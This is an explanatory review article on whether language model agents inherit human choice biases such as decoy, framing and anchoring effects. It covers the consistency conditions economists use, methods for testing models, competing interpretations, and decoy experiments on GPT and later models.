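# Do language model agents inherit human choice biases such as decoys and anchors?

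## Choice biases and how they are tested on a language model

A choice bias is a systematic tendency to base decisions on something irrelevant to what the chooser wants. Psychologists have documented many in people. For example, shoppers become more likely to choose a product when the shop adds a worse version of it (a decoy), and people's price estimates move towards a number they have just seen (an anchor). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote. Companies now build these models into agents that act for a user, for example by browsing a shop and putting a product in the cart. Researchers have therefore begun to run the classic experiments on models to find out whether agents have also learned human biases.

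Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a travel laptop within a budget but does not say how to trade weight against screen size. The shop stocks a 6-pound laptop with a 15-inch display and a 3-pound laptop with a 13-inch display, and either could suit the user. This is a delegated choice, one that an agent makes for a user who has not specified every criterion, and it can be swayed by influences that the user would never have endorsed. The agent's pick should stay the same if the shop also lists a third laptop that nobody has reason to buy, shows the laptops in the opposite order, or says that 9 out of 10 buyers keep a laptop instead of saying that 1 out of 10 returns it. A random number on the page, such as the last digits of an order code, should not change the agent's estimate of a fair price.

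### The consistency conditions

Economists express these intuitions as conditions on choice probabilities because people do not choose the same way every time. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006), a review of several decades of choice experiments, reports that participants who saw the same pair of similarly valued gambles twice typically changed their choice in about a quarter of cases. Let P(A | S) be the probability that a chooser takes option A from the choice set S, the options on offer in one decision.

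Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the condition that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. In the form that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave it in 1959, every choice set S that contains both A and B must satisfy

P(A | {A, B}) / P(B | {A, B}) = P(A | S) / P(B | S)

If buyers split evenly between two laptops and a third laptop then takes 10% of sales, the original two should end up with 45% each. Psychologists often test a weaker version of this rule, which requires only that the order of preference stay the same.

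Regularity is the condition that adding an option D cannot raise the share of an option that was already there:

P(A | S ∪ {D}) ≤ P(A | S)

Suppose the shop adds a 3.5-pound laptop with a 13-inch display, an example from Rieskamp and colleagues. It has the same screen size as the 3-pound laptop but is heavier, though it is still lighter than the 6-pound one. Researchers call the new laptop a decoy, the 3-pound laptop the target and the 6-pound laptop the competitor. Adding a decoy often raises the share of people who choose the target. This is the attraction effect, also known as the decoy effect or asymmetric dominance.

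In an invented example, a target and a competitor each get 50% of choices before a decoy is added. If the target's share then rises to 60%, regularity fails. Luce's independence condition fails too, because the competitor now has at most 40%, which changes the odds between the two. If instead the decoy takes 10%, the target 48% and the competitor 42%, independence still fails because the odds have changed, but regularity holds because neither original option has gained share. Two experimenters can therefore disagree about whether the decoy worked in the same data if one tracks the target's share of all choices and the other tracks its share against the competitor.

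Independence is also the more contestable standard. Suppose a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a blue bus, and so does each half the time. If a red bus is added that differs only in colour, Luce's condition implies that the commuter should drive only a third of the time. A sensible commuter would still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. Economists call this the similarity effect, and few would call it a mistake. Like the attraction effect, it is a context effect, a change in preference between two options caused by what else is in the choice set. In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) represent context effects by giving each option a value of its own plus a term for every other option present. A decoy adds a positive term to the target, a near-duplicate adds a negative term to the option it resembles, and independence holds when all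 such terms are zero.

Invariance, which covers both wording and order, is the principle that different representations of the same problem should yield the same preference (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*). The paper's first example of people violating it comes from a 1982 study of lung cancer treatments. Some respondents read that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, while all 100 radiation patients live through treatment. Others read the same figures as 10 deaths and none. The longer-term statistics were also equivalent in the two versions. Radiation was favored by 18% of respondents who read the survival wording and 44% of those who read the mortality wording, and experienced physicians were no less susceptible than clinic patients. This change in choice when the same facts are worded differently is called a framing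 effect. Position bias, a preference for an option because of where or when it appears, also violates invariance because reordering the options doesn't change the problem.

Anchoring involves estimates more often than choices. An uninformative number should not affect a judgement of what something is worth. The anchoring index measures how much it does, from 0 when the number has no effect to 1 when the estimate changes by as much as the number.

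### Turning a model into a test subject

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each candidate token i the model computes a score u, and a sampling rule turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j / τ)

The number τ is the temperature, which the experimenter can usually set. If the token "B" scores one point higher than "A" and no other token matters, the model answers B about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 88% at temperature 0.5. The share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, note that this rule is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, with scores in place of utilities. They could read the scores directly from models whose weights are public. For closed models such as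 GPT-4o, they asked the same question many times in isolated sessions and counted the answers.

The temperature setting affects whether a test detects a bias. At temperature zero, a decoy that slightly shifts the model's scores changes its answer only if a different option now scores highest, and then the model picks that option every time. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, looked at twelve published experiments on models and found that they used temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1, with no agreed standard.

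Buchanan and Foster used their method to test independence in a portfolio task. They offered twelve models two investments, then added a third that was worse than both, and scored how stable the odds of choosing one original investment over the other remained, with 1 meaning no change. Average scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Meta's small Llama 3.1. On a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 means they changed by about 17%. Every model still preferred the better investment when one option clearly beat the other. Because the added investment was worse than both originals, it had no target option to make more attractive, so the result shows that the models are sensitive to the choice set but does not show an attraction effect.

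The rest of the procedure resembles a laboratory study. The experimenter writes two versions of a prompt that differ in one feature, assigns runs of the model to them, and compares choice rates, the share of runs that end in each option. A move from 40% to 50% is a difference of 10 percentage points. Because every run can start with an empty memory, the same model can face both versions without remembering the other, which no human participant can do. The experimenter still has to control for the order of the options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested how sales phrases such as "best-selling" sway a model's recommendation. They showed each product first in half of the trials and put the phrase on each product equally often. They also warn that a model that always takes the first option will average exactly 50% for each product, which looks like indifference.

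A thousand answers from one language model should not be treated as a thousand participants, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models. All the answers come from one set of parameters with one training history. They may be independent draws from that model's own distribution, but they do not vary as people do, so statistics that assume they do will greatly overstate certainty. For example, in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) asked GPT-4 whether a shop's price rise was fair, repeating the question 100 times for each combination of price and assigned political outlook. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were identical.

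Repeating a prompt gives a more precise estimate of how one model responds to it, but only testing other products, phrasings and models can show whether the result holds for them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning sample sizes around distinct prompt conditions or clusters of runs. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials, but on only twelve pairs of products. They computed their margins of error by pair and acknowledge that the margins may still be too narrow with six pairs per category. Small changes of format can also greatly alter the results. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences.

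Repeating a test also helps measure noise. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. They had it sort customer queries into categories and ran every option set twice to see how much its answers varied with nothing changed, since this variation would otherwise have inflated the apparent effect of adding a category. After they subtracted this variation, adding a wholly unrelated category still shifted the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by roughly a fifth to a quarter, though the new category itself received at most 0.1% of the probability.

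The kind of model tested also matters. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a vast body of text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human annotators prefer. Lin notes that this feedback training can leave a model inclined to agree with whatever it reads. Nearly all commercial agents run on instruction-tuned models. Many of these also have a reasoning setting, which makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers can often adjust the amount of reasoning from none to high. Two experiments on nominally the same model may therefore have tested versions that choose rather differently.

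### Text tests and agent tests

Most of the evidence comes from text tests, in which a model reads one question and gives one answer. Buecheler and colleagues showed a model two product cards, each with a name, price, star rating and description. They asked which product it would recommend to a customer and told it to reply only "Left" or "Right". This format isolates a single influence well, but it leaves out most of what an agent does, because the options have already been found, summarised and placed side by side. The form of the reply can also affect the results. Wang and colleagues found that replacing open answers with a list of choices significantly changed what four models did in about half of a set of economic games.

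In an agent test, the model has to act. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents, running on six models, in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent used the shop's interface to choose one product from each of six categories. One version of the shop was ordinary. The other two each contained a nudge, which is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing options or materially changing incentives. One nudge was a preselected default, and the other was a message about what other people do. The researchers tested every model in each version under two reasoning settings, with an average of 100 agents for each combination of model, setting and shop version.

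An agent can go wrong at steps that a text test does not include. For example, the order of a results page may determine which product pages it opens, and it cannot fully evaluate a product whose page it never opens. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The experimenters hold the question and the documents fixed, change only the order of the first page of results or the record of earlier work, and follow the search through to the final answer. To test the effect of earlier work, they compare a history of failed searches with a neutral history of matching length, which separates the effect of failure from the effect of having more to read. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) stresses that real shops add a further complication because they are designed to shape people's choices. Software without human limits of attention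 may be more robust in such places, but this has to be tested.

### What "inherit" can mean

Saying that agents inherit human biases can involve up to three claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The mildest claim is that agents and people err in the same direction. For example, a decoy makes both more likely to choose the target. Models often pass this test. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replication work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects across dozens of psychological experiments. It reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

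Showing that a bias is about the same size in models and people takes more evidence than showing that it has the same direction. If a decoy raises a product's share of choices by 5 percentage points among shoppers and by 50 among agents, the direction is the same, but a seller would still treat the two as different markets. Comparing sizes requires human data from a comparable task, which many experiments on models lack. It also requires careful instructions, because a model that can play a biased shopper on request may choose quite differently when it shops for someone. Some researchers do want a model to imitate people. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), for example, examines how well models reproduce human biases in conversation.

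The hardest claim to establish is that a bias has the same cause in models as in people. Tversky and Kahneman trace framing effects to the way people evaluate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, with losses weighing more heavily than gains of the same amount. A model could show the same shift because certain words tend to occur near certain answers in its training text. Lin makes a similar point about social pressure, arguing that telling a model that everyone agrees with a statement may raise the probability of agreeing words without engaging anything like a person's wish to belong. Horton and colleagues add that training text includes much of published social science, including the classic bias experiments, so a model that reproduces a familiar result may only be recalling it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) concludes that answers to prompts are, by themselves, weak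 evidence about mechanism. To show a common cause, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model or compare models whose training differs in a known way.

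## Four views of what the experiments show

Researchers who find a human-like bias in a language model disagree about where it comes from, how long it will last and sometimes whether it is a bias at all. Four views recur in the literature, and many papers draw on more than one.

### The inheritance view: models learn to choose from people

According to the inheritance view, models acquire human choice biases in both stages of training. Base models learn from text that contains an enormous number of human choices, along with the reasons people gave for them. Later tuning favours responses that annotators approve of, and the annotators presumably share the usual human inclinations. If people favour a sure gain over a gamble that pays more on average, a model trained on their writing and then on their approval should favour the sure gain too.

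Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues attribute the biases mainly to tuning, the second stage of training. In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), they compared base models with tuned versions and concluded that tuning introduces human-like biases or amplifies existing ones. They suggest that the tuning data may contain many questions like those in the bias experiments, together with typical answers. They leave open whether the biases begin earlier, since tuning might only bring out behaviour the base model had already learned.

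Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, distinguish belief questions from preference questions. A belief question, such as how likely an event is given some evidence, has a correct answer, while a preference question, such as whether to take $500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000, does not. A chooser's answers to several preference questions can still be inconsistent with each other. They found that larger and newer models answered preference questions more like people do, and they conjecture that growing reliance on human feedback is part of the reason. If they are right, making a model more agreeable to people also makes its preferences less consistent.

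The weakest premise is that human text shows how people choose. People write more about unusual events than ordinary ones, and they write a lot about how people should decide. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, cite work showing that language models expect people to be highly rational, and argue that training on human data therefore does not guarantee human-like behaviour.

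### The machine-specific view: agents have biases of their own

According to resource rationality, an influential account of human bias, people choose sensibly within the limits of their time, attention and memory. A tired shopper who accepts the default option saves the effort of comparing it with a dozen others. An agent can read all the options at once and does not get tired. If human biases come from these limits, agents should be harder to sway than people.

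By contrast, Cherep and colleagues found that most of the models they tested reacted to nudges even more strongly than people, who are already sensitive to them, so they call agents "hypersensitive". Some models also gathered information in ways that few people would. In a game where revealing each fact about the options used up points, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without revealing any, while GPT-4o Mini often revealed so many that it lost much of what it could have earned. On this view, a model's final choices may resemble a person's even when it reached them quite differently.

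Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ask whether shopping agents are the optimisers of economic theory or "a new species of biased decision-maker". Their evidence favours the second. The three models in their main experiment preferred different columns of the same results page, and an update to one Gemini model moved its preference from the bottom row to the top. A bias learned from human text should be similar in every model trained on such text, and a routine update should not reverse it. It is hard to see how annotators' tastes would change which row a model prefers, even if, as a defender of the inheritance view could reply, companies use different annotators.

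Agents may have limited attention, as people do, because of the software around the model. The shopping agents in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* received only the part of a page that would be visible on a screen, had to scroll to read the rest and could take at most ten actions.

### The rationality view: biases fade as models improve

Many choice biases involve failing to work something out, such as which gamble pays more on average or whether one laptop is worse than another in every respect. Models have become much better at such calculations. Supporters of the rationality view infer that the biases are temporary and should shrink as models become more capable or reason for longer.

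Chen, Liu and colleagues provided the original evidence in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between two goods and repeated the task with 25 sets of prices. In different versions the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Some sets of choices cannot all come from one stable preference, although no single division is right or wrong.

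Suppose meat costs 1 point a unit and tomatoes cost 2, and a shopper buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes. The prices then swap, and the shopper buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Each purchase uses the full 100 points, though the other bundle would have cost only 80, so the shopper has in effect ranked each bundle above the other. Choices satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference if they contain no such contradictions, whether between two bundles or in a longer cycle. Chen and colleagues measured departures from the axiom with the critical cost efficiency index, the largest share of each budget at which the contradictions disappear. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, and this one scores 0.8.

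The model did very well when the researchers stated prices in the usual form, "1 point = X units". Although the budgets stayed the same, it did much worse when the researchers wrote the same prices as "Y points = 1 unit", or when they had it choose from a list of 11 possible bundles instead of dividing the points freely.

| Average consistency score | People, usual form | GPT-3.5 Turbo, usual form | GPT-3.5 Turbo, reworded prices | GPT-3.5 Turbo, list of 11 bundles |
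|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Of the simulated shoppers who chose at random, 99.9% contradicted themselves at least once, so the high scores in the usual format were not due to an easy test. The human scores come from a parallel experiment that divided 347 Americans among the three formats. People also became less consistent when the format changed, but the model's scores fell further. When prices were reworded in the task of sharing money with a stranger, the model tended to give more to whichever side had become more expensive to pay. Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on common patterns in text when the format was unfamiliar. Phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in writing about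 dividing money, and "all or nothing" is common in writing about options. The study is the best early evidence for rational models, but it also found a large framing effect, and its explanation of that effect fits the machine-specific view.

An agent may also make consistent choices that its user would not want. In the stranger task, Chen and colleagues estimated that the model put a weight of 0.512 on its own payoff, compared with 0.735 for humans, where 0.5 means equal concern for both parties and 1 means pure selfishness. An agent that divided a user's money this way could score a perfect 1 for consistency and still give away more than most users would want.

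Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models and found that larger ones tended to be less biased, though the improvement varied by bias. Bini and colleagues found that most of the advanced large models they tested gave mainly rational answers to belief questions. They conjecture that more data and computing power help such models identify statistical facts. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies found on classic tests.

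On the other side, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets, which gives a model fewer chances to contradict itself than a real shop would. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which giving a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that results in this area depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

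Buchanan and Foster raise a more basic objection. When a user's aims conflict, as return and safety do in an investment, the best option depends on how much the user cares about each aim. Analysis alone cannot determine that, so a model can reason well and still have no stable preference. Their twelve models ranked investments in a consistent order almost all the time, scoring from 0.857 to 1 on a test for cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Buchanan and Foster note that adding an inferior investment shifts the odds, but that this shift changes choices only when the options are nearly tied. That is somewhat reassuring, but less so for shoppers, who often delegate a choice because several products look about equally good.

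### The artefact view: some measured biases come from the test

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, argues that a model can give the answers typical of a human bias without having the bias. The model might be generally susceptible to the influence, or it might be recalling published results, a possibility Horton and colleagues raised. It might also have recognised the experiment and answered as a participant is supposed to. A test that uses the textbook wording cannot distinguish between these explanations.

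Another part of the argument is that following a cue can be sensible. If a prompt asks for the price of an invented commodity and mentions one figure, that figure is the only evidence available. Bose says that adopting it is arguably rational and need not be a bias. By the same reasoning, a "best seller" label is a fair reason to choose between two otherwise identical products. The argument applies only to cues that might carry information, so it would not justify an agent changing its estimate of a laptop's price based on the last digits of an order code.

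The wording of the prompts is another reason for doubt. Bose summarises an experiment by Pagliaro (2026) that measured eleven biases in eight models. For most of the biases, differences in phrasing contributed more uncertainty than chance variation between answers. Many effects were statistically significant when Pagliaro analysed individual trials but failed a stricter test across phrasings. Bose adds that averaging several biases into one score for a model hides the differences between them. In his own experiments, some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and one did not appear under any condition.

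The same doubts apply to good results. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* cites evidence that models often solve well-known problems by matching familiar word patterns, with little general reasoning. So a perfect score on a famous puzzle only weakly supports the rationality view, just as a human-like mistake only weakly supports inheritance.

### Where the views part

Several of these views can be true together. Bini and colleagues in effect hold two of them, that models inherit human biases in their preferences and that they are rational in their beliefs. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* describes agents as strongly biased even though they lack the mental limits that shape human biases, and also warns that they may "inherit and amplify human biases". Both statements can be true if human text determines the direction of a bias and something specific to the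 model determines its size. The artefact view can also be right about a model's answers to a textbook question but wrong about its choices in a shop, where it may have no experiment to recognise.

The conflict appears when researchers apply the views to one bias in one kind of task. Four questions then separate them:

1. Does the effect survive new material? If a model has a general disposition, an invented product should sway it about as much as the textbook example. If it is recalling an experiment, the effect should shrink. A surviving effect is harder to interpret than a vanished one, because a model may have learned how such experiments usually turn out and may apply that pattern to new content.

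2. Is the effect as large in models as in people? The machine-specific view predicts a mismatch, while the inheritance view in its stronger form needs a rough match. The answer may depend on the format. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more consistent than people with one statement of prices and lost more of its consistency than they did with another.

3. Does the effect shrink as models become more capable? Supporters of the rationality view expect it to. On the inheritance view, biases in preferences should persist or even grow as developers use more human feedback. Changes that follow no trend from one version to the next would favour the machine-specific view.

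4. Does the same process produce the effect in models and people? A person may take a middle option to avoid regret, for example, while a model may take it because even splits are common in text. One clue is whether models and people gather the same information before they choose.

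## Whether a decoy shifts a model's choice

Suppose a shop sells two portable speakers. One costs $80 and plays for 20 hours on a charge, and the other costs $120 and plays for 35 hours. The shop can make the $80 speaker the target by adding any decoy that costs between $80 and $120 and plays for less than 20 hours, such as one that costs $95 and plays for 18 hours. The $120 speaker, now the competitor, beats this decoy on battery life but not on price.

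To steer buyers the other way, the shop could add a speaker that costs $135 and plays for 30 hours. A speaker that costs $135 and plays for 15 hours is worse than both originals and gives no obvious reason to prefer either.

Suppose an experimenter asks a model to choose 200 times without the decoy and 200 times with it. The invented counts below show two possible results.

| Invented counts | Target | Competitor | Decoy | Target's share of all choices | Target's share against the competitor |
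|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 100 | 100 | – | 50% | 50% |
| With decoy, result 1 | 116 | 76 | 8 | 58% | 60% |
| With decoy, result 2 | 96 | 64 | 40 | 48% | 60% |

The attraction effect in result 1 is 8 percentage points across all runs, and about 10 excluding runs in which the model chose the decoy.

The first measure is the stricter test. A chooser might give each speaker a value and pick the one with the highest. The values may vary randomly from run to run, but they don't depend on which other speakers are on sale. With the decoy present, this chooser picks the target only in runs where the target also beats the competitor, and it would have picked the target in those runs without the decoy. Adding the decoy therefore cannot raise the target's share, so a rise from 50% to 58% breaks regularity and rules out every chooser of this kind. Result 2 does neither, because the decoy may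 have won 36 runs that would have gone to the competitor and 4 that would have gone to the target. It breaks only independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Buchanan and Foster showed that a language model's sampling rule looks like this kind of chooser. But the model computes its scores from the whole prompt, including the decoy, so the decoy can change the scores of the other two options.

Two related effects do not require an inferior option. The compromise effect is a rise in preference for an option when it becomes the middle one, as the $80 speaker would if the shop added a $50 speaker that plays for 8 hours. The similarity effect, as with the two buses, occurs when a new option takes sales mostly from the one it resembles. For example, a $125 speaker that plays for 36 hours would mostly take sales from the $120 one. By the same logic, a decoy should hurt the target, which it most resembles,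 so researchers were surprised to find that a decoy makes people more likely to choose the target, which is the attraction effect.

### What decoys do to people

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto first demonstrated the attraction effect in 1982. Many laboratory studies have replicated it, but it is less robust than its reputation suggests. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) describes two critical papers from 2014. In the first, Frederick and colleagues found the effect in four of five tests that described the options with numbers, but only twice when they used pictures, verbal descriptions or direct experience, such as tasting a drink. In the second, Yang and Lynn found a significant effect in 12% of 91 choice scenarios. The figure was 24% for scenarios with numbers only and 4% for the rest. Huber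 and his co-authors replied that the effect is reliable when experimenters keep to the main features of the original design.

Most experiments on models describe each option in text with two numbers, the format in which decoys work best on people.

Evidence from real purchases is mixed. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They inferred what each shopper could choose from by pooling the wines that customers bought in the same store on the same day. They then picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings. When the other wines on sale were, on average, more expensive and worse than one wine in a pair, shoppers' preference shifted towards that wine by roughly 1%. The shift was much smaller among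 frequent wine buyers. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that wines nobody bought are missing from the inferred choice sets, so the data leave out the purest decoys. The study also relied on natural variation between stores rather than randomly assigned decoys.

Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, ran an experiment on a flight search site that recommended the cheapest and the fastest itinerary at the top of its results. For some searches they added a decoy, a third recommendation that was worse than one of these two (the target) but not the other (the competitor). Across more than 140,000 searches, the decoy did not generally increase bookings or move them towards the target. This held regardless of how many options the site showed, how similar the target and competitor were, how much was at stake or whether people used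 a phone or a computer.

Kato and colleagues worked with a Japanese platform where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. They emailed 7,584 randomly chosen artists who offered two plans, suggesting that they add a third that cost more than the existing two but offered nothing beyond the more expensive one. Only 4.4% added one, compared with 0.9% of artists who got no email. Sales clearly rose only for artists whose earlier sales were in the middle half, and the rise came from more subscribers, with no increase in what each one paid. The paper reports a gain of about 5.7%. But the underlying estimate is 5.75 on a logarithmic scale, which would normally mean a rise of more than 300-fold, so the experiment doesn't reliably show how large the effect is.

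The human benchmark therefore depends on the setting. A decoy can shift choices considerably in a numerical laboratory task, but in a shop it may shift them by a percentage point or two, or not at all.

### The hiring experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The most informative decoy experiment on language models is in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024). Valkanova and Yordanov told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated, to act as a fair and experienced recruiter and choose one candidate for a job. Itzhak and colleagues had already reported a decoy effect in models' choices between products.

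The prompt described each job's two qualifications as equally important. For a nursing post, the target had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, while the competitor had 6 and 3. The decoy had 2 and 5, so it was worse than the target on both but better than the competitor on patient care. Valkanova and Yordanov put the candidates in every possible order, because models tend to favour particular positions and letters. They read GPT-3.5's choice probabilities directly and sampled 100 answers from GPT-4 for each order. They measured how much the target's share of all choices changed when the decoy was added, so a positive result violates regularity.

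The decoy raised the target's share in all six jobs for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineer, where one qualification was an academic degree. When Valkanova and Yordanov gave the decoy the same degree as the target, the effect appeared there too. The average effect was larger for GPT-4, the more capable model.

They then tried decoys with every combination of qualifications. A decoy that was worse than only one of the two candidates, whether the target or the competitor, helped that candidate. A decoy worse than both made little difference, as with people. When both qualifications were years of experience, the effect was strongest for decoys that were strictly worse than the target on both. When one was a degree, it was strongest for decoys that shared the target's degree. The models also responded, though less consistently, to phantom decoys, candidates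 who were better than the target but could not be hired because they had no work permit. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. For example, a candidate with 1 and 8 years of experience made the target look like the balanced choice.

GPT-4's choices shifted in response to a wider range of added candidates than GPT-3.5's did, and the shifts varied more in size. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models are harder to distract, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

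In another version of the experiment, the candidates differed in gender, which the prompt indicated only with "his" or "her" instead of "their". With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender. In two of the jobs, adding a male decoy made the model less likely to choose the better-qualified woman. Valkanova and Yordanov cite a human study in which male decoys helped male candidates more than female ones. They suggest that any shared feature, even an irrelevant one, makes the target and decoy easier to compare. With GPT-4, a decoy of the same gender as the target worked better in some jobs and made no difference in others.

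A warning in the prompt about the attraction effect did not significantly change the average bias in either model. The warning explained the effect, gave an example of a biased choice and offered advice on avoiding it. For GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for two jobs, house cleaner and social psychologist, and slightly strengthened it for the others. Four different descriptions of the recruiter's role made no significant difference either.

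These results would give job applicants a reason to submit a second, slightly worse CV under another name. A decoy can also appear by accident, such as when a database still holds an old CV next to the current one. But the experiment had only six jobs and two qualifications per job, and the models had to answer with a single letter. It did not test whether letting them reason first would change their choices.

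A second experiment from 2024 used ratings instead of choices. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) had people and language models rate the credibility of online medical information with and without a decoy. Both groups showed decoy effects, but the effects were more widespread across topics and conditions in the models. A decoy effect is harder to justify in ratings than in choices, because rating one article as more credible doesn't require rating another as less credible.

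### Later tests disagree

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for the attraction, compromise, similarity and repulsion effects. In the repulsion effect, the reverse of attraction, a decoy near the target drives choices towards the competitor. All four effects appeared in the models, though the decoy positions that produced them differed somewhat from those that work on people. The effects persisted when the researchers asked for suggestions or a list of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use chatbots. Since attraction and repulsion can both occur in the same model, an experiment with just one decoy position may find either effect, or neither.

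Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, found a similar effect in simulated commuters. When they added a toll road that was worse than the existing toll road, traffic moved from the free road towards the original toll road. The model only judged which routes had worked well each day, and a fixed formula turned those judgements into traffic, so the study is weaker evidence about how a model chooses by itself.

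The clearest negative result comes from a study of digital twins, which are language models given a person's answers to over 500 questions and asked to respond as that person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 501 people and their twins the same three purchase decisions. One was between two products, one included a decoy, and one included an option that made the target a compromise. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans, and the researchers wrote all the descriptions from scratch so that no model could have seen them in training.

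| | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy added | More choices of the target (p = 0.01) | No significant change (p = 0.10), leaning against the target |
| Target made the middle option | No significant change (p = 0.38) | Fewer choices of the target (p < 0.001) |

The twins chose the target far more often than people did in every condition, which left a decoy little room to raise the target's share. This is a simpler explanation for the result than the suspicion that models show the attraction effect only when they recognise a textbook experiment. On the logarithmic scale that such analyses use, an effect that raises a share from 50% to 60% would raise a share of 90% only to about 93%. The lack of room cannot explain why the compromise option reduced choices of the target, though. The twins were also imitating particular people, which is a different task from choosing well for a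 user. They did it poorly, matching their own person's choice between two products only 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

There is little direct evidence on agents that operate a shop's web pages. According to Halimeh and colleagues, Kevin Bösch tested such agents in *Biased decisions of large language models* (2025) and found that the decoy effect carries over from text to agents that use a graphical interface. Bösch is one of those colleagues, and the group's own grocery-store experiment included no decoy.

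### What is known about 2026 models

Few experiments have tested a true decoy on models released in 2026. Several have changed the choice set in other ways, and they show that current models' choices still depend on which options are offered.

In Buchanan and Foster's tests, the added investments that shifted the odds were worse than both originals. Such options barely affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the hiring experiment, and they barely affect people. The tests differ in too many ways to show that newer models are more affected by such options, but Buchanan and Foster's result matches the human pattern poorly.

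*Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports a similar instability in survey answers. In its example, a model asked how important family is gives 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". If the researcher removes "not at all important", which the model hardly ever chose, the figures become 75% and 15%, and the odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1. Regularity also fails, because "very important" has a larger share when "not at all important" is available.

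Rajput and colleagues tested the commercial model Jev directly for the attraction effect and found a similarity effect instead. Besides unrelated categories, they added one that resembled the correct answer's strongest rival. This hurt the rival, whereas a decoy helps its target in experiments with shoppers. The odds moved towards the correct answer by about 10%, or about 20% when the new category came first in the list. Adding a category that resembled the correct answer had no detectable effect. But categories have no price or battery life, so none of the additions was inferior to the rival in the way that a decoy is inferior to its target.

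The same experiment included a version of the red bus problem, in which the added option paraphrased the rival. The table compares the measured probabilities with those predicted by Luce's condition and those expected if Jev treated the paraphrase and the rival as fully interchangeable.

| Average probability | Before | Predicted by Luce's condition | Predicted if interchangeable | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
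| Correct answer | 66% | 49% | 66% | 64% |
| Rival | 34% | 26% | 17% | 24% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | – | 26% | 17% | 12% |
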